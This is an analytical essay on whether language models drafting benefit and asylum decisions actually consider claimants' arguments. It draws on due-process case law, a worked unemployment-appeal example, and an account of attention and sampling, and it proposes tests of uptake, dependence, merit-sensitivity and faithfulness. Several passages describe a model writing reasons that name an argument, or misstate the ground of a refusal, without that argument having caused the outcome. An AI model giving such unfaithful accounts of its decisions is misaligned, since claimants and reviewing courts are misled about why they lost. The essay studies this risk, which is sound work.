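# Can an AI decision-maker respond to the arguments put to it, and can anyone show that it did?

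## The right to be heard and how a language model decides a case

The right to be heard is a party's right to put its case to a decision-maker and have the decision-maker consider it before deciding. Courts owe it to litigants, and public agencies owe some version of it to people whose benefits, licences or immigration status they rule on. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. Few of these proceedings look like a trial. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) describes federal schemes that range from full evidentiary hearings to short interviews, with the constitutional guarantee of due process setting a minimum wherever life, liberty or property is at stake. Some agencies now hand part of this work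 to large language models, which are AI systems that take in text and produce text. A model can receive what a party files, but it is much less clear whether it can consider what it receives and whether anyone could show that it did.

Take an invented appeal. A care worker on the night shift at a residential home resigns and applies for unemployment benefits. The agency refuses, because in its view she left voluntarily and without good cause. She appeals and makes three arguments:

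1. She did not really resign, because her manager told her to quit or face dismissal.
2. Even if she did resign, she had good cause. The home left one worker alone with thirty residents at night, she complained twice in writing, and nothing changed.
3. The employer sent in its account after the deadline, so the agency should have disregarded it.

After the hearing, a language model drafts a two-page decision upholding the refusal, and an official signs it. The decision has the correct dates and contains this sentence: "The appeals office has considered the claimant's concerns about staffing, but they do not amount to good cause."

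Neither the filing stamp nor the sentence in the draft proves that the second argument was considered. The stamp proves only that the argument arrived, and the model might have written the same sentence even if the staffing complaint had played no part in the refusal. The care worker's submission is everything she filed or said. It contains three arguments, each a single point offered as a reason to decide one way. The deciding model is the one whose output becomes the decision or the draft of it. The decision system is that model together with the software steps and the people around it.

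The facts are typical of claims for this benefit. Magesh and colleagues describe a process in which an adjudicator asks whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and whether she lost her job through no fault of her own, and the employer may dispute her account. Claimants sometimes mention staffing or safety only in passing, and the adjudicator must then find out whether the issue meets a legal test. A hurried reader could easily miss an argument like the second one.

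Nevada has built a system close to the one in the example. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google tool that takes in the documents and other information from an appeal hearing, checks them against state law and produces a ruling, which the referee who held the hearing must approve. In March 2026 the state employment agency planned to start using it within weeks. While testing the tool on old appeals, staff had found that it sometimes cited the wrong law and did not gather information from all the appeal documents. The director said the agency had fixed both faults.

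How much the referee's signature adds depends partly on how long the referee spends checking the draft. In 2025 a state official told Route Fifty, for *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), that the draft took two minutes and the referee's check another three to five. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reports that turnaround time fell by up to 75 percent. Both figures should be treated with caution, because poor accuracy was still delaying the rollout and by 2026 a spokesperson was estimating 10 to 30 minutes for human review. The referee does at least hear the claimant in person. The British asylum system uses a model at a different stage. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation published in October 2026, reports that the Home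 Office uses a summarising tool in every asylum decision, and that the department's subject experts checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July.

### What a hearing is for

In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013, text from The National Archives), the UK Supreme Court explained why hearings matter. The case concerned prisoners whom the board had refused an oral hearing. Lower courts had asked mainly whether a hearing would help the board. The Supreme Court accepted that this is one purpose of a hearing, since a decision-maker who receives all the relevant information and sees it tested is likely to decide better. A psychiatrist on the board had written that evidence given at a hearing could reverse a preliminary view of a case.

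The other purpose is respect. People whose rights are at stake should be able to take part in the decision if they have something relevant to say, because they are "beings capable of explaining themselves", as the court put it, quoting the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A judge in an old case gave the example of Adam, whom God called on to make his defence before passing sentence, although an omniscient judge could learn nothing from hearing it. (The court also named a third value, the rule of law, since officials who listen are more likely to stay within the law that binds them.) A prisoner therefore did not have to show any particular chance of success to get a hearing. Likewise, the care worker may have a right to have an argument considered even if it loses.

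These purposes call for different evidence. Under Nevada's contract, the tool must reach decisions that state workers judge correct 90 percent of the time. That is a reasonable test of whether the decisions are good, but it doesn't show whether the tool considered a particular claimant's argument, because a system could reach the right result in nine appeals out of ten from the employer's papers alone. Even with a high success rate, the care worker could still complain that nobody considered what she said.

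In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue that the right to be heard also requires a decision-maker who is open to persuasion, since one who has prejudged the question cannot give a fair hearing. But they add that a judge who always sides with the cleverer advocate is no longer exercising judgment. So a model that gave way whenever a claimant mentioned staffing would be no better at hearing claimants than one that never did.

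### Decisions with no place for an argument

Older automated systems mostly fail well before this point. Imagine that the agency decided the appeal with a score:

score = a × (months in last job) + b × (previous claims) + c × (resigned: 1 or 0)

The designers choose the three inputs in advance, and the weights a, b and c are the same for everyone. The last input in the care worker's file is 1. The sum has no term for her complaint about night staffing, so the complaint doesn't affect the score, however good it is.

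Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in 2013 to detect fraud. It used branching rules instead of a score, with much the same result. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When the software found a mismatch between a claimant's record and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, the rules produced a finding of fraud by default. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to a finding of intentional fraud, even where she had indicated that she gave no false information on purpose. The program had no step for determining intent, which was the whole issue. A consultant had advised the agency to cut back the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the one about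 an honest mistake.

According to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* on FindLaw, claimants could attach a statement and evidence to the form. They could also protest a finding and eventually reach a judge. The ruling left open whether the forms themselves breached due process. But the ticked box decided the automated finding. Having a human make the finding would not have helped much, because staff who did so by hand applied the same rules. Magesh and colleagues put the number of false accusations at more than 20,000.

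A language model removes this obstacle, because it receives the care worker's second argument as she wrote it, even if no designer foresaw it. The drawback is that the argument could have made a difference, but nobody can tell whether it did by reading the program. With a score or a set of rules, anyone who has the formula can prove that an argument made no difference.

### From case file to verdict

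Software first cuts the file into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words or pieces of words. English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Appeal hearings in Nevada can last five hours, according to Route Fifty. At 150 words a minute, a hearing that long produces 45,000 words of transcript, or about 60,000 tokens, not counting the exhibits. Many current models can take in several times as much. The model cannot consider any part of the file that falls outside the window or that the surrounding software never puts there.

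The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that each update every list. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In the early layers, the list for the word "staffing" may reflect little beyond the word itself. In later layers, it may also carry the information that the claimant complained about staffing and that the employer never answered the complaint. The updates depend on billions of values set during training, and no programmer wrote a rule about staffing.

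Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one token's list to another's. For each token, the model computes a matching score with itself and with every token before it. It turns those scores into weights that add up to one, then mixes information from those tokens into the current token's list in proportion to the weights. Each layer does this many times in parallel. A token cannot draw on later tokens, but the whole file comes before the outcome, so the model can draw on all of it when writing the outcome. The second argument can affect the outcome only through these transfers, either directly or through tokens in between, and there are a great many possible routes.

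The last layer gives a score to every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, a step called sampling, then adds that token to the text and runs the model again for the next. Suppose that at the point where the draft states the outcome only two words are in play, "denied" and "allowed", and that the score for "denied" is higher by a gap d. Then

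P(denied) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. With d = 2 and T = 1 the probability of "denied" is 88 percent. If the agency ran the same file a hundred times, the care worker would win about twelve of the runs. Lowering T to 0.5 brings her down to about two. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top-scoring word, although small rounding differences between runs on shared hardware can still tip a close call.

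The same arithmetic shows how an argument can change the odds without leaving a visible trace. Suppose the gap would have been 3 without the staffing complaint, making a refusal 95 percent likely. Including the complaint then raised her chance of winning from about 5 percent to 12 percent. Most drafts would be refusals either way, so the single draft in her file could not show that the complaint had raised her chance.

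Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer. Because every token joins the context for later ones, the model can use this text as working space. For example, an observation about the written complaints in the third paragraph of the reasoning can influence the verdict at the end. The reasoning also adds randomness, since one different word early on can change everything after it. The verdict, which may be a word in the draft or an entry in a separate field, is the part that changes the claimant's position.

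### Reasons that mention the argument

In the example, the model wrote that the appeals office had considered the staffing concerns. Models learn from human writing, and further training rewards answers that people rate highly. Good decisions usually address the losing party's points one at a time. A model is therefore likely to write a sentence that names the staffing complaint and dismisses it whenever the complaint is in the file, regardless of what led to the refusal.

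Whether the written reasons could have contributed to the verdict also depends on which the model writes first. If the draft opens with "The appeal is denied", the model generates all the reasons with the refusal already in its context, so they cannot have contributed to the word "denied". If the verdict comes last, the reasons may have contributed to it, but the outcome could have been almost certain from the first page of the file. The sentence about staffing does show that some mention of staffing reached the model, though that mention might have come from the employer's account of events rather than hers.

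*Position: AI's growing due process problem* goes further and argues that AI in its current form cannot guarantee due process. Part of its case is that researchers lack technical answers about what causes an AI system's decisions. Experiments can test how far that is true, at least for a single argument in a single file. An agency can run the care worker's appeal again without the staffing complaint, which no one can do with a human referee who has already heard that complaint.

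The report therefore starts with what the law counts as considering an argument, and then covers what it could mean for a machine to respond to one. It next follows the care worker's second argument through four questions: whether it reaches the deciding model intact, whether removing it changes the decision, what the activations can show about its effect, and whether the written reasons describe that effect accurately. A model might still respond to an argument because of its length or its position in the file, so the report then examines whether legal merit or presentation changes the decision. The final topics are the use of such evidence when a claimant challenges a decision, and the questions that remain open.

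## What the law counts as considering an argument

Courts worked out what it means to consider an argument long before machines decided cases, in disputes over cattle markets, welfare payments, visas and evictions. Their answers differ, but they all expect a decision-maker to do more than receive what a party files, without expecting every argument to change the result.

### Who has to do the considering

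In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The agencies sued, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any evidence or argument, and that he knew only what his staff had told him about the case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the order could not stand if this was true, because the statute required a "full hearing" and, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear".

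Another official, the Acting Secretary, had heard the oral argument, but that did not make the order valid, because he took no responsibility for the result and the Secretary, who did, had allegedly heard nothing. Hughes allowed assistants to take, sift and analyse the evidence, and the parties to argue in writing, but the officer who made the decision still had to "consider and appraise" the evidence himself.

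An agency could easily recreate this split with AI. Suppose the official who signs the care worker's refusal has read only the two-page draft. The official would be responsible for the decision without having read her case, and the model that processed her whole submission holds no office and cannot be held responsible. Calling the model an assistant would not solve this, because under *Morgan* an assistant's analysis can inform the officer's judgment but not replace it. Nevada's arrangement is safer in this respect because the referee who signs the decision also held the hearing.

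When the Kansas City case came back, the Secretary testified that he had "dipped into" the record "from time to time to get its drift". It held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits. He read the market agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, discussed the 180 draft findings with his staff, and signed them after changing a few rates. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that he understood the evidence well enough. It struck the order down because the officials who drafted the findings had also argued the government's side, and the market agencies saw the findings only when the order arrived. That objection would apply to a drafting model if a government agency had set it up to favour the government's side, for example through instructions the claimant never saw.

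The stockyards ruling of 1936 rested on a statute, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* rested on the Constitution. New York City let welfare recipients talk to a caseworker and write to the official who decided whether to stop their payments, but they could not appear before that official. The court held that they must be able to speak to the decision-maker before the payments stopped. It reasoned that most recipients could not write effectively, and that a written statement did not let them adapt their argument to the points the decision-maker seemed to think important. It also found a caseworker's second-hand account inadequate, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them.

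*Goldberg* relied heavily on how desperate people are when they lose the money they live on, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the court declined to require the same kind of hearing before disability benefits are ended. *Goldberg*'s objections to paper procedures still matter here. A model that reads a file once and returns a draft gives the care worker no chance to notice that her second argument needs more support. An agency's summary of her case could also have the same faults as the caseworker's account.

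Australian judges have described more fully what considering an argument involves. The High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022) concerned a citizen of South Sudan whose visa the government had cancelled after a court sentenced him to 12 months in prison. He wrote that he would face persecution, torture and death if Australia sent him back. The High Court held that the minister's delegate had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what he wrote. It noted in a later case that the statute contains no express duty to do this.

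The four verbs require less than they seem to. The delegate had recorded the man's claim but declined to decide it, because he could apply for a protection visa and officials would assess the danger then. Aisles' *Plaintiff Seeks Revocation of Decision to Cancel Visa*, a short online case summary, explains that the delegate gave the claim no weight, and that the majority considered this lawful although other approaches were open. Justice Edelman dissented under the title "A sentence of death", which Honnery (2022), in *Justice deferred*, takes as a measure of the stakes. The man did apply for the visa, and he was in immigration detention for the two years the department took to refuse it.

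One reason for this restraint is that a stricter standard could give judges too much power. Australian courts have sometimes used the phrase "active intellectual process". Aisles cites an earlier ruling, *Ayoub*, in which the court warned that judges could use this vague phrase to reopen the merits of almost any decision.

In Europe the duty falls mainly on courts. Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and in *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993) the European Court of Human Rights held that a court must properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence, although it may decide which of them are relevant. A Swiss judge had remarked during public deliberations that he had not had time to study the whole file. The European Court accepted that this could worry the losing party but found no proof that the judges had failed to examine his appeal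 properly. Article 103(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives everyone a right to a hearing in court, which the Federal Constitutional Court interprets as a duty to take note of what the parties submit and consider it. A claimant could invoke Article 103(1) against a court that heard her appeal, but she would need other rules against the agency that first refused her.

### Which arguments need an answer

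No court in this group requires a written answer to every argument. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) gives the fullest account of what a decision's reasons must cover. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies, without properly addressing his legal arguments. The court held that reasons must "meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns raised by the parties". It did not require an answer to every point, because that would paralyse agencies. But if an official fails to grapple with a central argument, a court may doubt that the official was paying attention to the case at all.

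The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar rule. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), it held that courts must give reasons but need not answer every argument in detail. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction had argued that the landlord's claim came too late, an argument that would have won him the case if it was correct. The Spanish appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning the argument, so nobody could tell whether it had rejected the argument or forgotten it. The European Court held that an argument of that kind needed a specific and express reply.

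The German rule is similar. Courts need not discuss every submission. But if a court's reasons omit the core of a party's submission on a question central to the case, the Constitutional Court will infer that the court did not consider it, unless the submission was irrelevant on that court's view of the law or obviously lacked substance. *Goldberg* requires less. The official should state the reasons and indicate the evidence behind them, but need not write a full opinion or make formal findings.

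Under these tests, the care worker's first two arguments both need an answer, since either would win the appeal if it were right. The third is harder to classify, because disregarding the employer's late account might leave the agency with no evidence to contradict hers, or might make no difference if the agency had the same facts from another source.

The sentence in the draft may not sufficiently answer the second argument, because it does not mention the thirty residents or the two written complaints and gives no legal test for good cause. Caselaw Ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, a guide to Canadian case law, reproduces a passage explaining that reasons which merely "summarize arguments made, and then state a peremptory conclusion" seldom help a court understand why the official decided as they did. Canadian Lawyer's *The new grappling game of administrative law* reports that in *Ahmed*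 (2020) the Federal Court overturned a decision because the official had not meaningfully grappled with an academic's expert opinion that the applicant would be at risk in Sudan.

*Vavilov* also requires fuller reasons the more severely a decision affects someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood. In Canada, the care worker would therefore have a good argument that the draft is inadequate, and she could make it without knowing anything about how the model works. In the United States, her position would be weaker if she could rely only on *Goldberg*'s minimum, although she could still object that the sentence cites no evidence.

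### A duty about the mind or about the reasons

The agency could fix that sentence in seconds by instructing the model to mention every important fact and apply the legal test to each argument. The next draft would then contain a careful paragraph on night staffing, even if nothing else had changed.

Whether that would be enough depends on what the duty requires. The *Morgan* ruling of 1936 and the Australian verbs describe something the decision-maker does, and a polished document is no substitute for it. The German formula also describes an activity, though courts usually judge from the written reasons whether it took place. The European Court of Human Rights treats examining arguments properly and giving reasons as two related duties. Under *Vavilov*, courts review the reasons themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada called them the "primary mechanism" by which decision-makers show that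 they listened, so a draft that answers the central arguments well does much to satisfy the test.

With human officials, the difference between considering an argument and addressing it in the reasons seldom matters. An official who writes a detailed answer to the staffing complaint has almost certainly thought about it, and writing may expose a weakness in the reasoning. *Vavilov* relies on this second effect when it describes drafting reasons as a discipline. An official who signs a finished draft loses much of that discipline. A model's draft could satisfy a test based on reasons and fail one based on consideration. Conversely, the staffing complaint might raise her chance of winning even though the draft never mentions it. She would then have good grounds to challenge the reasons, although her argument had influenced the model.

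Some courts come close to asking whether an argument influenced the decision, but only when they decide whether an omission matters. The German Constitutional Court sets a judgment aside only if the judges might have decided differently had they considered the neglected point. Similarly, under *Vavilov*, an official's interpretation of a statute is unreasonable if the official ignored a key element of the statute and might well have reached a different result by considering it. A court can only estimate what a human official would have decided. Even when the challenge succeeds, Canadian courts usually send the case back, and the official may reach the same outcome with better reasons.

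### How courts establish that a person considered something

Courts cannot observe an official thinking, so they begin by presuming that the official considered the arguments. German courts generally assume that judges took note of what the parties submitted, and *Kraska* shows how hard such an assumption can be to overcome. The best-known American statement of the presumption is in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the last of the Supreme Court's stockyards rulings. Justice Frankfurter wrote that cabinet officers who decide cases, like judges, "are assumed to be men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

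By then the Secretary had been questioned at trial about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The agencies stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials urged points in their favour. Frankfurter held that the trial court should never have allowed the questions. He reasoned that examining a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts owed an administrative agency the same respect. He quoted the 1938 ruling that it was not a court's role to probe the Secretary's mental processes, but left out its condition, "if he gave the hearing which the law required". The omission matters because what an official read may determine whether there was a hearing at all.

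The bar has exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the same court allowed officials to be questioned after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and accepted that questioning might also be necessary where officials had made no formal findings. Most claimants can show neither, so they have to rely on the written record.

A bare statement in that record that an argument was considered does not settle whether it was. The 1933 order contained the words "careful consideration of the entire record", and Hughes held in 1936 that such recitals were not conclusive, since otherwise an official could satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The model's sentence about staffing is a recital of the same kind. A claimant does better when the reasons omit an argument that could have decided the case, because Canadian, German and European judges may then infer that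 nobody considered it. A fluent answer to the argument normally prevents that inference. This works tolerably well for people, who rarely write detailed answers to arguments they have ignored, but language models can easily produce such answers.

### Should courts extend the presumption to a model?

There is a reasonable case for doing so. A presumption assigns the burden of proof, and it need not rest on any theory of the mind. Agencies decide a great many cases, and government lawyers warned in the first *Morgan* case that tribunals could become unable to function if every losing party could demand proof of careful thought. The claimant could still point to gaps in the reasons. Reasons written by humans are also imperfect evidence, since a judge may settle on an outcome early and write the justification afterwards.

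But the presumption has support when applied to people that it mostly lacks when applied to a model. Judges and many officials take an oath, which binds them because they understand the promise and face consequences for breaking it. An agency can instruct a model to consider every argument, but the model makes no promise and faces no consequences for ignoring the instruction.

The reasons for relying on a human adjudicator's training apply partly to a model. An adjudicator learns the relevant law and practises applying it, often under supervision, and a court can reasonably expect those skills to appear in the next case. A model's training may also make it good at legal tasks, but a general success rate, like the one in Nevada's contract, is weak evidence of how it handles one claimant's unusual argument. An update to the model or its instructions may suddenly change its behaviour.

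A judge can infer from an official's explanation that the official considered an argument, mainly because the judge knows from experience what it takes to read and answer one and can assume that another person does it in roughly the same way. If an official explains why two written complaints were not enough to give the care worker good cause, the judge can infer that the official understood the complaints and weighed them. A model that writes the same explanation has clearly processed the complaints in some form, but the explanation does not show that they affected the refusal, and the judge has no comparable experience of models from which to infer that they did. A model may well do something that deserves to count as considering an argument, but a court would need evidence of it.

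When a model drafts a decision, a superior can still discipline the official who signs it, and voters and legislators can still hold the agency to account. This gives the official a reason to check the draft, but the official also needs time to do so. A court could fairly presume that a referee who heard the claimant and spent half an hour with the file considered her case. It could not fairly presume the same of an official who spent three minutes reading only the draft.

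Courts also have less reason to avoid examining how a model reached a decision than how an official did. Questioning officials takes their time and may threaten the independence of their office. An agency can run an appeal through the model again without summoning anyone, and a model has no judicial independence to protect. Michigan's fraud software is a warning against trusting a program merely because an agency has adopted it. Courts should therefore keep the presumption for what officials did themselves, but an agency that relies on a model's consideration of an argument should have to offer evidence that the model considered it. This would not require a trial over every draft, because the agency could rely on the official's work alone if the official read the submission and made an independent decision.

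### The strictest and the most lenient tests

No single court imposes everything in the first list. It combines the most demanding parts of the tests above. A decision-maker must:

- read, identify, understand and evaluate what the party submitted, using assistants for analysis but making the judgment in person;
- base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing;
- answer expressly any argument that would decide the case if it were right;
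- explain that answer from the facts and the law, in more depth when the person's livelihood or liberty is at stake.

The most lenient parts of the same case law ask much less. A decision-maker must:

- learn the substance of the case, if necessary from the parties' briefs and discussions with staff;
- respond to a serious claim at least by noting it and leaving it to another procedure that will assess it;
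- give a short statement of reasons and evidence where the law requires reasons at all;
- leave no gap in the record serious enough to overcome the presumption that they considered the case.

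## What it would mean for a machine to respond to an argument

To show that a model considered an argument, rather than presume that it did, we first need to define what that involves. No court has given a definition detailed enough to test, but philosophers of law and of action have worked out most of its parts.

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, described adjudication as the procedure that guarantees the person affected by a decision an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair should also be impartial, but he doesn't owe farmers a chance to argue about their cattle. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument has failed in his duty, whereas a voter can doze through a campaign broadcast without blame. Because the affected person can take part only by arguing, Fuller concluded that the proceeding is a farce if the decision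 is not even presented as rational.

Fuller used the same idea to identify disputes that courts should not take. When a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares", the right home for each painting depended on where all the others went, so neither museum would have had a clear issue to argue. Fuller's test concerns the role an argument can play in a procedure, and it can be applied to a model without first settling what kind of thing a model is. But it gives no way to tell whether an argument influenced a decision or merely came before it.

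### Deciding because of an argument

Philosophers of action face the same problem with people. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but for some other reason. A referee might read about the night staffing and allow the care worker's appeal only because the employer's lawyer was rude to him. The staffing would justify the ruling but not explain it. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it helped to cause it. Similarly, the draft that refuses her appeal mentions the staffing argument, but the argument may have had no influence on the refusal.

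Davidson later stressed that even a causal link is not enough. In an example he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted this death and his attempt caused it, yet it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he never chose to loosen it. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

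Software could produce both kinds. Suppose the care worker's staffing argument, with her two complaints attached, makes the file too long for the context window, so the program drops the last document, the employer's account. With nothing to contradict her, the model allows the appeal. Her argument caused her to win, but only by pushing out the other side's evidence. Or suppose everything fits, but the description of frail residents alone at night makes "allowed" more likely because distressing passages in the training text often came before sympathetic replies. A description of her mother's illness, which has no bearing on good cause, would then have worked just as well.

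Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action. Keil defends him on this in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, and *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that nobody needs a general criterion. An agency can do without one because it only has to detect the likely wrong ways for an argument to cause a decision. It can detect most of them by varying the argument's merits. If the argument worked by pushing out the employer's account, a long but irrelevant attachment would work too. If it worked through harrowing language, a weak staffing argument in that language would do better than a sound one in dry language.

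### Four conditions

A deciding model responds to an argument, and its decision gives a true account of that response, when four conditions hold:

1. Uptake: the argument reached the model with its content intact.
2. Dependence: the decision, or its probability, would have differed had the argument been absent or different.
3. Merit-sensitivity: better arguments move the decision more than worse ones, whatever their order, length or style.
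4. Faithfulness: the stated reasons correspond to what actually produced the decision.

Without uptake, a model may respond well to the wrong argument. Suppose a summarising tool reduces the care worker's account of thirty residents, one worker and two written complaints to "claimant was unhappy with staffing levels". The model could weigh that sentence correctly and refuse her claim because the sentence is a poor argument, without ever receiving the better argument she made.

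Dependence rules out decisions like those of the scoring formula described earlier, which had no term for night staffing. Merit-sensitivity excludes the deviant routes and also protects the employer. If a model allowed every appeal that contained a staffing complaint, its decisions would depend heavily on such complaints, but they would not change when the employer showed that a complaint was false.

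Faithfulness is a separate requirement, since a model could meet the first three conditions and then misreport what it did. Suppose the care worker was refused because she didn't ask for a day shift before she left, but the draft gives lawful staffing as the reason. The model did respond to her argument, but she will spend her next appeal proving that the staffing was unlawful, which will not help her. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) describe a design that would almost inevitably fail this condition. One program would score disability claims by how closely their wording matched past successful claims, and a chatbot would then write an opinion in the style of a human adjudicator to justify the score. They reject this combination, but would accept scoring with no written justification, outside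 the ordinary procedure, where it speeds up payments to people in urgent need.

### An argument that deserves to lose

Many arguments lose even when a tribunal considers them properly. Suppose the state accepts unsafe staffing as good cause only if the employer had a fair chance to fix it, and the care worker sent both complaints in her last week. A careful referee reads the staffing argument, decides that a week was too short, and refuses the appeal, while a careless one refuses it without reading that page. Both would also refuse if the argument were removed from the file, so comparing only the outcomes with and without it would not show which referee had considered it.

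If she had complained for three months, the careful referee would have allowed the appeal and the careless one would not. Dependence therefore has to be defined over a range of files, including some with a stronger argument than hers.

A similar idea appears in the philosophy of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, ask whether an action came from a mechanism of the agent's own that responds to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them among the philosophers who think that a responsible agent need not have been free to do otherwise. They look instead at how the mechanism that actually operated would respond if the reasons were different. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), their mature view is that the mechanism must have regular receptivity and weak reactivity. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons,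 and it is regular if the agent recognises them in a pattern that makes sense to others. Reactivity is the ability to act on those reasons, and weak reactivity requires only that the mechanism would do so in at least one possible situation.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that weak reactivity is not enough, and for adjudication he is surely right. A model that refused every staffing claim except one in which a resident had died would be weakly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza had to allow for weak-willed people, whom we hold responsible even though they see what they should do and don't do it. An agency has no reason to make that allowance for software, and should expect the software's decision to change at roughly the point where the argument becomes legally strong enough to win.

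The invented figures below continue the earlier example, in which the staffing argument raised her chance from 5 to 12 percent. They show the chance that each of three models allows the appeal.

| Staffing argument in the file | Model that weighs the argument | Model that ignores it | Model that reacts to any mention of staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One short-staffed night, no complaint | 6% | 5% | 12% |
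| As she filed it | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| Three months of complaints, and an inspector had found the staffing unlawful | 73% | 5% | 12% |

All three models would probably refuse her appeal. Even a thousand runs on the file as she submitted it would not distinguish the first model from the third, because both allow the appeal in about 12 percent of runs. They differ only on the weaker and stronger versions. The last row can also show that a model is open to an argument that has no effect as filed. If the first model had allowed the appeal in 5 percent of runs in the third row and 73 percent in the fourth, it would have been open to her argument, but the argument as filed would have been too weak to have an effect.

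One difficulty with judging dependence this way is that an inspector's finding is new evidence as well as a stronger argument, so a model that changes its decision only when the finding is added may be responding to the inspector and not to the complaints. Strengthening the argument in small steps is better, such as adding a second month of complaints and then a third, and lawyers should rank the versions before anyone runs them. Another difficulty is that a mechanism able to respond to an argument may not have done so in a given case. A referee who weighs staffing arguments well may have been too tired to do so on the day. An agency can hold a model's version, settings and the rest of the file constant, but chance still affects each run, and in some runs the chain of thought may never mention the complaints. Testing a range of files therefore shows how likely the model was to take the complaints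 into account, but does not prove that it did so in the draft the official signed.

Overdetermination can hide whether a model responds to an argument, both when an appeal succeeds and when it fails. If the care worker wins, and either of her first two arguments would have been enough, removing the second won't change the decision even if the model relied on it. Davidson discusses a similar puzzle that Harry Frankfurt raised, about a man who freely does what outside forces would have made him do anyway. Davidson answers that the result would have come about regardless, but whether the man does it intentionally still depends on him. In the appeal, the agency can test the second argument by removing the first and then varying the second. A refusal may also have two sufficient grounds. If the care worker had earned too little to qualify for benefits, no staffing argument could succeed, and a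 model would be right to refuse every version of her file. To learn whether the model responds to the staffing argument, the agency would first have to change the earnings in the file to an amount that qualifies.

### Whether a model can respond to reasons at all

Some legal scholars would say that no pattern of decisions, however good, could amount to a response. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two creatures that can predict every judgment word for word. The Martian works out from the positions of particles what ink will appear on the page, and the syntax monster works it out from statistical patterns in earlier texts. One of them replaces the judges of a court and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully cite only particles, and the monster only how regularly some strings of characters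 follow others. Neither answer attempts to justify the order. The written ruling will contain good reasons, because it matches what a human judge would have written, but the creature did not decide on the basis of those reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that the same is true of any AI judge, however accurate, because it decides from correlations.

The argument rests on the premise that if a model works by correlation, a legal rule or a party's argument cannot be the basis of its decision. It does not assume that machines are unconscious or fail to understand language, and it does not rely on an idealized view of human judges. Even a judge who mechanically applies a rule passes the test, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question.

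That premise is doubtful. Developers first train a language model to predict text, but how the trained model processes a file is a separate question. To predict how a good referee would rule on night staffing, a model may have to compute something that works like the legal test for good cause and apply it to the facts in the claimant's submission. The content of her argument would then help to cause the outcome, which is much of what Davidson required of a reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that people's legal reasoning takes place at the level of conscious thought, which is higher than the level of brain cells. For models, he treats statistical processing as the highest level there is. Researchers can investigate whether some models also have a level at which a rule about good cause helps to cause the outcome, but a thought experiment that assumes the answer cannot settle that question.

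Ebrahimi Afrouzi is more persuasive against the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that an AI judge need only give good reasons for its decision, whether or not they explain how it got there. In a close case the law may support more than one outcome, so the losing party has to accept the result partly because of how the court reached it. Reasons composed afterwards cannot show how the court reached it, which is another argument for faithfulness. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that juries, which give no reasons, remain a difficulty for his view.

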